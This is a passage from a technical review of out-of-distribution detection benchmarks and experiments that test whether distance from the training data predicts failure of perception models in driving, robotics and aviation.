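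The false positive rate at 95 per cent true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution images, so lower is better. A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR@95. For example, if in-distribution and OOD scores both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart, the AUROC is 0.92, but the detector accepts 36 per cent of OOD images at the 95 per cent threshold.

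Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at that threshold. If one detector scores a tenth of OOD images above every in-distribution image and the rest below every in-distribution image, its AUROC is 0.90 and its FPR@95 is 10 per cent. If another detector's scores for in-distribution and OOD images follow two normal distributions of equal spread, the same AUROC corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 43 per cent. A vehicle's detector runs at one threshold, so FPR@95 is closer than AUROC to what the vehicle's engineers need.

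Some detectors have settings that researchers must tune. As an example for the ImageNet benchmark, Yang and colleagues describe choosing a setting by its AUROC on a validation set that includes OOD images from the OpenImage-O collection. The test set includes other images from the same collection. This probably makes the tuned detectors' scores slightly higher than they would be in a vehicle, whose makers can't tune on a sample of the unexpected inputs it will encounter.

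### From measured closeness to sorting by hand

An early measure of how near two collections are is the confusion log probability, which Winkens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained several networks on both collections together, with the classes of both as possible answers. For each image x from the OOD collection, they added up the probability that the networks assigned, on average, to the in-distribution classes. The measure is the logarithm of the mean of these sums:

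CLP = log [ mean over x of Σ c_k(x) ]

Here c_k(x) is the average probability for class k, and the sum runs over the in-distribution classes only. If the networks put 5 per cent of their probability on these classes for OOD images, the CLP is log 0.05, or about −3.0. At 0.1 per cent, it is about −6.9. Values closer to zero mean a nearer pair. The calculation needs labelled OOD images for training, so it can be used to grade a benchmark but not to assess something new that a vehicle meets.

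Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed how much near detection depends on the network. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set, they raised the AUROC from 85 to more than 96 per cent by using a vision transformer pre-trained on a much larger dataset. The result is less surprising because that dataset probably contained many of the CIFAR-10 classes that were supposed to be new to the network.

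OpenOOD replaced measurement with judgement. Yang and colleagues sorted collections into two groups by hand for each training set. For CIFAR-10, the groups were:

| Group | Collection | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Near | CIFAR-100 | small photographs of other objects |
| Near | TinyImageNet | small object photographs |
| Far | MNIST | handwritten digits |
| Far | FashionMNIST | small grey images of clothing |
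| Far | Texture | surface patterns |
| Far | Places365 | scenes |

Near collections are defined as differing from the training set only by a semantic shift, while far collections also have an obvious covariate shift. When a detector separates MNIST from CIFAR-10, nobody can tell from its score whether it reacted to the digits or to the white strokes on a black background. Neither group includes familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. This is the most common case for the motorway function, for example when it encounters lorries at night.

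*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) filled this gap with full-spectrum detection. The benchmark adds images with a covariate shift to the in-distribution side, and the detector should accept them. For ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists the additions as ImageNet-C (corrupted images), ImageNet-R (other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a fresh sample of the same classes).

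A simple example shows why full-spectrum detection is harder. A detector that responds only to image style would have an AUROC of 1 on a far-OOD set with an unfamiliar style and 0.5 on a near-OOD set with a familiar style. If half of the in-distribution images also had an unfamiliar style, the AUROC would fall to 0.75 on the far set and 0.25 on the near set, which is worse than guessing. Real detectors are less crude, but *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that full-spectrum detection was a significant challenge for every approach it tested. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, helped in both the standard and full-spectrum settings.

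Some collections also changed groups between the two versions. The 2022 ImageNet benchmark classed Texture, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD, but not iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) or OpenImage-O. Version 1.5 classes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD, and its near group consists of two other collections, SSB-hard and NINCO. The training set and the images' distance from it were the same in both versions, but harder test sets had become available, and the older ones looked easy by comparison.

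### How large the gap is

The table gives AUROC in per cent for near and far detection, in that order, for four detectors in the 2022 OpenOOD results. The first detector uses only the network's highest class probability. ViM combines the network's class outputs with the part of the feature vector that is unlike the training features.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
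| Highest class probability | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 69.3 / 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.5 / 88.8 | 51.4 / 70.1 | 68.3 / 94.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 | 80.8 / 98.0 |
| ViM | 88.0 / 92.7 | 74.9 / 82.4 | 79.9 / 98.4 |

For the nearest-neighbour detector, the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD performance is 2.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 17.2 points on ImageNet. For the Mahalanobis distance detector, the gap is about 22 points on CIFAR-10, and its performance on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 is barely better than chance.

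On CIFAR-100, 8 of the 13 detectors that needed neither extra data nor special training had a lower AUROC on the far group than on the near group. These included the detector that uses the highest class probability. Far shifts are therefore not reliably easier to detect than near ones, at least for detectors that use only the network's outputs.

These results are dated, and newer detectors may well do better. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, which they name as a weakness, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. The differences of 15 points or more are too large to dismiss as noise, and they fit the explanation that new classes in a familiar style have features close to the training data. The ImageNet gap is based on the 2022 sorting of datasets into near and far, in which iNaturalist was not yet far-OOD, so it cannot be compared with a gap under the later sorting.

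*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod and colleagues, 2025), a medical imaging benchmark, divides shifted data into three groups: covariate-shifted in-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD. Scans of a familiar condition from an unfamiliar machine would belong in the first group. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, reports that detectors that use the network's features perform best on this benchmark. It contrasts this result with an earlier study of medical images, in which no detector beat the highest class probability across all sources of failure. Good results on photographs of everyday objects are therefore weak grounds for choosing a detector in another field.

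### Measuring closeness with CLIP

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier went back to measuring. They passed every collection through CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, and scaled each vector to length 1. They then calculated four distances between a training set and each candidate OOD collection:

- The Fréchet distance treats the two sets of vectors as its two samples.
- The kernel inception distance (KID) is a squared MMD with a polynomial kernel. They averaged it over 50 random subsets of up to 1,000 images from each set.
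- The centroid distance of an image z is 1 − max z·μ_c, where μ_c is the average image vector of training class c, rescaled to length 1. The result for a collection is the average over its images.
- The text distance is the same except that a text vector t_c replaces μ_c. They built t_c from 80 standard phrases containing the name of the class.

The centroid and text distances depend on the classes, but the Fréchet and kernel distances do not. Each collection becomes a point whose coordinates are its four distances, standardised so that none dominates because of its units. The k-means algorithm, with k = 3, then divided the points into groups called near, mid and far. It assigns each point to the nearest of three centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

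Here are some of the results for two training sets:

| Training set | Collection | KID | Fréchet | Centroid | Text | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0002 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.79 | near |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN (scenes) | 0.0015 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | mid |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.0020 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 | mid |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.0021 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.83 | far |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.0008 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.73 | near |
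| TinyImageNet | iSUN (scenes) | 0.0012 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.75 | near |
| TinyImageNet | Places365 | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.76 | mid |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.0025 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 | far |

SVHN (house numbers) has the largest Fréchet distance from CIFAR-10 of any dataset tested, but it falls in the mid group because its centroid and text distances resemble those of iSUN and similar scene datasets. Places365 is further from every CIFAR-10 class and falls in the far group. When TinyImageNet is the training set, SVHN stands out on both the Fréchet and kernel distances and is the only far dataset, while Places365 is in the mid group. OpenOOD, which has only near and far groups, puts both SVHN and Places365 in the far group for the CIFAR datasets.

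SVHN is the farthest dataset from both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by Fréchet distance alone. Its classification as mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet therefore depends partly on giving four distances equal weight.

### How stable the groups are

Three versions of CLIP ranked the collections in similar orders. For the Fréchet, kernel and centroid distances, the rank correlation between any two versions was at least 0.83, where 1 means the same order. The text distance was much less stable, with an average correlation of 0.58 and a low of −0.33 for CIFAR-100, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier advise against using it alone. Dropping it did not change the groups. Switching the clustering method to Ward's produced identical groups in all 12 combinations of training set and CLIP version, and switching to average linkage did so in 8.

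The choice of three groups has weaker support. Different numbers of groups were compared by their average silhouette, a measure of how much closer each point is to its own group than to the next one. The average was 0.45 for two groups, 0.46 for three and 0.43 for four, and these differences are small. Four or more groups were rejected because at least one group then always contains a single collection, but that already happens with three groups for TinyImageNet, whose far group is SVHN alone. On ImageNet, the same rule selected two groups instead of three.

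Each training set has only eight OOD collections, so the near, mid and far groups also depend on which collections the researchers included. The standardisation uses the spread of all the collections, so adding a very unusual one, such as pure noise, would bring the standardised values of the others closer together and might merge the mid group with the near group. The groups are a reasonable way to organise an experiment, but an engineer could not use the boundaries between them as distance thresholds for other data.

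Another limit is that CLIP and the classifier may be sensitive to different image features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that CLIP is poor at separating fine-grained classes such as aircraft variants, and that models of its type mostly capture what an object is rather than details such as a scratch on it. A classifier that relies on texture or background may be confident about a collection that CLIP places far away, if the collection shares those features with a training class. Grouping the collections by how hard they are to detect on other networks would be a more direct test, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier have not done this.

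### Which detectors do best at each distance

The same experiments compared 22 detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked them separately for each combination of collection, training method and run, then used statistical tests to identify the top detectors that did not differ significantly from one another. They did this for VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and for a vision transformer that started from pretrained weights.

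| Group | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | no consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, Energy | kernel PCA error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

Energy and maximum logit use the network's raw class outputs, and NNGuide adjusts the energy score by the image's similarity to training images. CTM measures the angle between an image's features and the direction of the closest class, while fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. Kernel PCA error measures how poorly a compressed description of the training features reproduces the new image's features.

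On VGG-13, scores based on raw outputs do well on near shifts, and scores based on feature geometry do well on larger ones. The likely reason is the length of the feature vector. Doubling the length roughly doubles the raw outputs, so a very strange image with a long vector can look like one the network classifies confidently. CTM uses only the vector's direction, so the length doesn't affect it. This explanation is plausible, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier class it as exploratory.

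The main tests made many pairwise comparisons without correcting for their number, and the pattern is less clear after a correction. The average top group grew from 2.8 detectors to 5.0, and on VGG-13, CTM was in 10 of the 12 top groups for near shifts instead of 6. The evidence that geometry-based detectors work on larger shifts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail on small ones.

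The choice of metric also affects the results. The main ranking used areas under risk-coverage curves, which combine results over all thresholds. In that ranking, detectors that use the network's features made up 49 per cent of the top groups for near shifts and 81 per cent for far ones. With FPR@95, which uses a single threshold, the shares were 52 and 61 per cent, a much smaller increase.

Using only near and far groups can hide differences between detectors. For CIFAR-100 with the vision transformer, eight detectors tie for the top in OpenOOD's far group. With separate mid and far groups, kernel PCA error alone is at the top in the mid group, while Residual and ViM share the top in the far group.

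A developer can't just look up the best detector, because nobody knows in advance how far the next shift will be. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a program to recommend a shortlist of detectors from eight measurements of a network's own geometry, without any OOD data for that network. They trained it on results from VGG-13 networks and applied it to networks of a related type, ResNet-18. They scored each shortlist by how much worse its best detector did than the best of all 22. This shortfall was smaller than that from always using CTM, by 55 per cent for near shifts, 75 per cent for mid shifts and 80 per cent for far shifts.

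Much of that improvement came from scoring each shortlist of about eight detectors by its best member. Random lists of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement in every group. For mid shifts, the shortfall was 3.56 with CTM, 1.38 with a random list and 0.88 with the recommended one. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the recommended list did about as well as a random one. The developer would also still have to pick one detector from the list.

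### What a benchmark without an ODD leaves out

None of these benchmarks has a written ODD, and their images lack the attributes needed to check one, such as a rain reading or speed limit. A researcher who finds that a detector flags 90 per cent of SVHN therefore cannot compare that result with the limits of an ODD. The benchmarks also treat each dataset as entirely in or out of distribution, whereas a single recording can leave an ODD partway through, for example when the rain rises past the motorway function's limit.

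The separate group for covariate shift is the closest that a benchmark comes to a small shift inside an ODD. However, data belongs to this group if it has the same classes as the training data, whether or not the ODD permits the conditions. Frames with rain of 20 mm/h would count as covariate-shifted in-distribution data because the lorries in them belong to a training class. The benchmark would penalize a detector for flagging these frames, even though such rain is outside the vehicle's ODD.

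Benchmark scores also don't show what share of alarms in service will be real, because neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of every 100,000 frames are OOD, the detector with an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR@95 of 36 per cent flags 64 of them, along with 4,995 ordinary frames, so about 1 alarm in 80 is real. To calculate this share, engineers need to know how often OOD inputs occur in the target operational domain, which no benchmark of unrelated image collections can tell them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that results from image classification may not carry over to finding objects in a scene or to changes over time, both of which driving involves.

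A detector can even have a perfect benchmark score and be useless at the border of the ODD. Suppose a detector distinguishes only day from night, and does so without error. Its AUROC is 1 on a benchmark with daytime training images and a night-time OOD set. If it must instead separate permitted rain from forbidden rain on the motorway, and half of the frames on each side were taken at night, its AUROC is 0.5.

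## Experiments on whether distance predicts failure

A distance threshold protects a system only if the model makes more errors beyond the threshold than below it. OOD benchmarks don't test this, because they score a detector on identifying which dataset an image came from, regardless of whether the model gets the image wrong. A few experiments have measured both distance and failure, and found that failures become more common on average as distance grows, but with large exceptions. Distance also predicts failure much less reliably for a single input than for a group of inputs.

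### Driving with one, two or three changes

The Hamming distance between two sets of conditions is the number of attributes on which they differ. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used it to test driving models in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings. They described each environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). They trained the main models in a single environment, a rural road with cars on a dry summer day, and tested them in environments that differed from it in one, two or three factors.

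Each model steered from camera images, so an early mistake changed the images it received next. An episode lasted 200 simulator steps, or about 7 seconds, and counted as a success if the vehicle finished without an event such as a collision. Each environment had 100 episodes. The table gives the average percentage of successful episodes by the number of changed factors.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
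|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames at a time | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

For the first three models, success falls with every additional change, so distance predicts failure on average, but the size of the drop varies widely. The convolutional network lost 59 points at the first change and less than 2 points over the next two, so a threshold of two changed factors would have been reached only after nearly all of the loss. The 16-frame model lost almost nothing at the first change, but it already failed in 39 per cent of episodes in its own training environment.

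The fourth model takes its image features from BLIP-2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images and text. Its success rate hardly fell and was slightly higher with three changes than with two. Versions with features from two other pretrained networks, CLIP and DINO, showed the same dip and recovery. Part of the recovery comes from the choice of test environments. The three-change average for the BLIP-2 model covers only three environments and leaves out the model's two worst, both dry urban streets on a summer day.

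But some of the effect is real. The BLIP-2 model succeeded in 60.6 per cent of episodes on an urban street by day, which is one change from the training environment. Two changes away, it succeeded in 84.8 per cent on an urban street at night and 80.7 per cent in urban rain by day. With 100 episodes in each environment, these differences are too large to be due to chance. The model needs about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h covers 39 metres, so it could not drive a real car.

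### Which changes cost most, and whether the losses add up

Mallak and Maalouf also averaged the drop in success from each change across their models, relative to each model's success in its own training environment. Moving from a rural to an urban scene reduced success by 31.2 per cent, moving from day to night by 31.0, replacing cars with animals by 10.3, and rain by 6.9. All four changes have a Hamming distance of 1. Engineers could weight each factor by the drop it causes, but they would first have to measure the failures that the distance was supposed to predict.

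The two changes that most reduced the simulated models' performance would also fall on different sides of the motorway function's ODD, which permits night driving but excludes urban streets. Both reduced performance by about the same amount. This is some evidence against the assumption in the operational terms that a shift inside the ODD is small.

Some seasonal changes reduced performance far more. Performance fell by 9.6 per cent from summer to autumn and by 84.6 per cent from autumn to spring. The larger drop is weak evidence that spring is especially difficult, because the model trained on autumn data had only one training recording, while the main models had 14.

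The measured loss for an urban scene at night was 28.6 per cent. This is less than the loss for either change alone, and the two separate losses add up to about 62 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that a model relies on. For an urban scene with rain and animals, the loss was 22.3 per cent, compared with a sum of 48.3 per cent for the three separate losses.

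Other combinations caused much larger losses than either the urban scene or night alone. The loss was 81.0 per cent for a change from spring to summer and day to night, and 68.8 per cent for a change from autumn to summer and day to night. Mallak and Maalouf count such pairs among those whose combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than for the urban scene at night, since the seasonal pairs again come from models with different training data.

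The success rate at a given distance depends on the training data. Two models used the same type of transformer and were each trained on five recordings. After one change, the model trained on summer recordings succeeded in 65.5 per cent of episodes, and the one trained on winter roads with snow succeeded in 98.0 per cent. After three changes, the rates were 36.3 and 40.5 per cent. An engineer therefore can't apply one model's distance threshold to another, even if both have the same design.

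The study has no written ODD, and its factors are coarse. Rain is either present or absent, so the results can't show whether the rain limit should be 5 or 10 mm/h. Mallak and Maalouf list this and the reliance on simulation as limitations.

### A robot far from its ordinary conditions

Counting changed factors requires someone to list the factors, but measuring a distance between feature vectors does not. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured such a distance for a real robot arm that learns to insert a USB connector. During learning, before the arm carries out each action, a network called the safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation, such as excessive force, and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a separate recovery program takes control.

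Shithil and Liu then shifted the conditions by adding unfamiliar objects and rearranging cables, without changing the task or the definition of a violation. Ordinary runs had an average Mahalanobis distance of about 1.2 in the critic's features, while shifted runs exceeded 8.5. Shithil and Liu compared their critic with three others. Balanced accuracy, in the table, is the average of the share of unsafe runs that a critic flags and the share of safe runs that it does not flag. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

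| Critic | Balanced accuracy, ordinary / shifted | Unsafe runs flagged, ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| SEVI | 0.84 / 0.74 | 82% / 57% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.79 / 0.64 | 82% / 43% |
| One network with random dropout | 0.73 / 0.58 | 67% / 40% |
| One network, risk estimate only | 0.70 / 0.58 | 58% / 51% |

All four critics did worse in the shifted runs, which is consistent with the assumption behind a distance threshold. SEVI did worse only because it missed more of the unsafe runs, 43 per cent compared with 18 per cent before the shift. The share of safe runs in which it raised no alarm rose from 86 to 91 per cent. Missing an unsafe run is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, and SEVI missed more of them even though its own uncertainty could trigger an alarm.

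The experiment compares only two groups of runs, so it can't show where accuracy begins to fall or whether a distance of 8 is worse than a distance of 4. The result makes an alarm threshold between 1.2 and 8.5 look reasonable for this robot, but Shithil and Liu didn't test one. They used the Mahalanobis distance only to describe the size of the shift.

### Object detection over many distances

To see how failure changes with distance, researchers need many distances between the two extremes. Chen and Wang (2025) trained an object detector, YOLOv5, on street scenes from the CARLA simulator for *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with a supervisor from Volvo Cars. To produce these distances, they added noise to images from each simulated town, including some training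 images, to imitate dust and stains on a camera. They used more than 20 strengths of two kinds of noise, one grainy and one blocky.

Distance here is the Euclidean distance between an image's hidden-layer features and the centre of the training data. The performance measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detected and true objects share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. IoU fell as distance rose, for both kinds of noise and in every simulated town, and grainy noise generally lowered it more.

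This supports a distance measure, but less strongly than the curves suggest. Adding noise to an image both moves its features and hides its objects, so distance and error were bound to rise together. The relationship may be less regular for natural differences between scenes.

Images from the reference town had distances of about 180 to 200, those from other towns 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs 260 to 280. Chen and Wang's threshold of about 240 is harder to defend because it falls in the middle of the range for the other towns. The detector was trained on images from seven CARLA maps, so it may have learned from some of the towns that the threshold partly excludes.

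They tested the threshold on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the flagged images raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354, a gain of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as a 24.6 per cent improvement. Researchers commonly count an object as found only if the IoU is at least 0.5, so the detector was close to useless on these images before and after the filtering. To protect the system, the threshold would have to be much lower, at a distance where the detector still works.

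Chen and Wang acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and that IoU ignores how much each object matters for driving. They also warn that a strict threshold could discard slightly unusual inputs that a real vehicle has to handle.

### Distance and accuracy over a batch

SafeML, a family of methods for monitoring models in use, applies the same idea to a batch of inputs. It compares recent inputs with the training data by measuring distances between their cumulative distributions, such as the KS distance. In the procedure described in *Keep your Distance* (2022), the system collects inputs in a buffer, computes the distance, and checks it with a p-value from resampling. If the distance is below a threshold set by the user, the system accepts the model's decisions. A person can also step in when the data have shifted.

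*Keep your Distance* cites an earlier SafeML experiment in which accuracy fell as the distance grew. This negative correlation justifies the approach, but to set a threshold, engineers also need to know how much accuracy the model loses at each distance. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which applies the approach to machine learning on quantum computers, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

Much of the recent work on SafeML extends it to new uses. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists versions for time series and for the features inside a network, and applications including drone inspection of wind turbine blades. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, now cites SafeML. The citation shows industry interest, but it isn't evidence that the distances predict errors well enough to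 support a safety claim.

Experiments on traffic lights help clarify when a batch distance works. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tested a controller trained by trial and error. With the total number of vehicles fixed, throughput relative to demand fell as the KS distance between the training and test traffic rose. The distance compared how traffic was split between signal phases.

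The next test kept that split fixed and changed the total traffic. The controller did best with about 4,000 vehicles, close to the number in training, and worse with more or fewer. The KS distance compares proportions, not totals, so it stayed the same even when performance fell.

A measure that uses counts may avoid this blind spot. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (2025) adapts GEH, a formula that traffic engineers use to compare vehicle counts. Across 20 scenarios, travel time rose and throughput fell as the distance increased, most reliably for controllers that had learned from data. For road vehicles too, a distance can predict only failures caused by changes in the quantities it compares.

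### Right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones

Even a strong relation over batches leaves many single inputs on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor should look for errors directly. With Ω(x) for the true answer to input x, they write the scope of a model f as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

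A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set depends on the model, so a monitor that is perfect for one network may be poor for another, even if both were trained on the same images. A perfect OOD detector, by contrast, depends only on the training distribution.

One example brightens test images from CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of the original images, and on 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Accuracy falls as the shift grows, as a distance threshold requires, but correct and incorrect classifications overlap heavily. At a factor of 2 the classifier still gets about four images in five right, so it is unclear whether a monitor should reject them.

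The accuracies are enough to calculate how well a perfect OOD detector would catch errors. Suppose it receives 10,000 original and 10,000 brightened images and rejects exactly the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Share of all errors rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% |

For the smallest shift, the detector misses a quarter of the errors, and 80 per cent of its rejections are unnecessary. It does better as the shift grows. But it never catches the 630 errors on the original images, because by definition it accepts every original image.

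Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with two networks and 27 OOD datasets, nine for each of three training sets. A third of the datasets had new classes, a third had covariate shift, and a third had deliberately altered images. With new classes, every rejection was correct by definition, but the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in over half of the cases. Under covariate shift, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

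The experiments also compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations of dataset and network. The monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection. For example, a monitor that draws boxes around the training features caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in this way at recognising OOD data. A developer who picks a monitor by its OOD benchmark score may therefore not get the one that best detects errors.

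*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same standard and scores monitors by the wrong predictions they reject. It points out that models often get some of their own training images wrong. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Distance to the nearest training image can't identify these errors, because each image is in the training set and so its distance is zero. Distance to the centre of a class might, because Guérin and colleagues found that many of the misclassified images were outliers in a plot of the features.

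### Small changes made on purpose

Another counterexample is adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, often with high confidence. A person usually can't see the difference. An altered image is very close to a normal one in pixel distance, so a threshold on that distance would accept it.

A distance between features may detect some of these inputs, because the alteration has to change the features to change the output. Researchers have tested several OOD detectors for this purpose. But when a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output, the Lipschitz constant is large, and the theoretical bounds on error are too loose to guarantee much.

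In the experiments by Guérin and colleagues, the perfect detector rejected every altered image because the researchers gave it labels identifying them, which a real detector would not have. Even with these labels, the perfect detector caught a smaller share of the classifier's errors than it did with new classes, and it rejected many altered images that the classifier still classified correctly.

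These inputs require an adversary, so they can't be used to estimate how often a vehicle will fail in ordinary rain. But they show that a small distance does not prove an output is safe.

### What the detectors measure

According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), feature-based OOD detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and output-based detectors test whether the model's prediction is unconfident. Neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution. Only a few feature dimensions help to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs, and a model usually can't identify them without OOD examples. The paper concludes that some detection errors are irreducible.

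This differs from the objection by Guérin and colleagues, who reject the goal of detecting whether an input belongs to a distribution. An engineer who cares only about wrong outputs might accept a detector of unusual features if unusual features and errors occur together, but for a new class they often don't. If a network gives a scooter rider nearly the same features as a pedestrian, the distance is small even though the label is wrong.

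Some apparent failures of distance come from mistakes in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 once that class was removed. The detector had correctly scored the class as familiar. The paper describes the 2025 criticism as complementary, and correcting one benchmark does not reduce a model's errors on familiar images.

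### A warning when nobody knows the right answer

Supporters of distance measures can reply that a vehicle in service has no labels, such as the true position of every lorry, against which to check its perception model. A distance requires only the input and a record of the training data, so the vehicle can compute it when it has to act. Hodge and colleagues give OOD detection the role of revealing when operation no longer matches the assumptions behind the model.

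Guérin and colleagues don't really dispute that. They also build monitors without examples of unsafe inputs, and they say that most OOD methods can serve as error monitors unchanged. But they want developers to measure how many wrong predictions a monitor rejects during testing, when labels show which predictions are correct. The two positions are compatible if engineers use distance as the signal on the road and labelled errors to test whether that signal predicts failure.

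SEVI provides the best evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity can prevent harm. Letting high uncertainty trigger the recovery program, in addition to estimated risk, cut the arm's unsafe events from an average of 32 to 15 per three-hour session and raised the final program's success rate from 66 to 83 per cent. The uncertainty also fell as Shithil and Liu added training runs from a region where the arm tended to get stuck, which suggests that it reflects missing data.

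However, these results support distance thresholds only indirectly. The signal was the critic's learned uncertainty, not its Mahalanobis distance, and the counts come from the learning sessions, not the separate tests under shifted conditions. Shithil and Liu also needed labeled runs, 50 successful and 50 failed, to set the two thresholds. A developer with no recorded failures could still set a threshold by quantile, but wouldn't know how many errors lay beyond it.

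Together, the experiments justify treating a large distance as a reason for caution, such as slowing down or sending the recording to someone who can label it. They give much less reason to trust an input because its distance is small. The CIFAR-10 classifier made 63 errors per 1,000 on its original test images, all of which a perfect OOD detector would accept. If the motorway function had the same error rate on familiar images, that rate would be 63 times its target of 1 per 1,000, and the detector would raise no alarms.

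## Experiments with a written operational design domain

The driving models in the simulator and the CIFAR-10 classifiers had no written ODD, so those experiments can't show whether leaving an ODD makes a model fail. A few other tests combine a written ODD with a monitor for unusual data. Most come from aviation, where developers who follow guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) check both the range and the distribution of a model's inputs. In one of these tests, the model did almost as well outside its ODD as inside, while in another it did far worse outside.

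### Three threats and three monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, tests a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. They sort the inputs that could make such a network fail into three classes of "data threat":

- An ODD violation is an input from conditions in which the system is not meant to work, such as an approach that is too steep.
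- An OOD threat is an input from inside the ODD that is unlike the training data, such as a blurred image.
- An in-distribution error is a familiar input that the network gets wrong anyway.

The network may cope with an input from either of the first two classes, whereas the third contains only failures.

Each class has its own monitor, and an image has to pass all three in turn. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the written limits. The OOD monitor then examines the image itself. If both accept it, the network looks for the runway, and the out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's features or outputs for signs that the image is outside the set on which the model is correct.

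Under this scheme, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors are out-of-model-scope monitors, although most researchers call them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues reclassify them because an alarm based on the network's features could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one. The division makes each monitor's purpose clearer, but leaves the OOD monitor without the features that most successful detectors use.

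### An approach cone and the images outside it

The ODD has four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the weather must be clear and the time daylight, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone limits six quantities:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
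| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The aircraft may be up to about 390 metres to either side of the centreline at 3 nautical miles (5.6 km), but only up to about 10 metres at 0.08 nautical miles. The limit on sideways position therefore depends on distance, and separate ranges in metres couldn't express that dependence.

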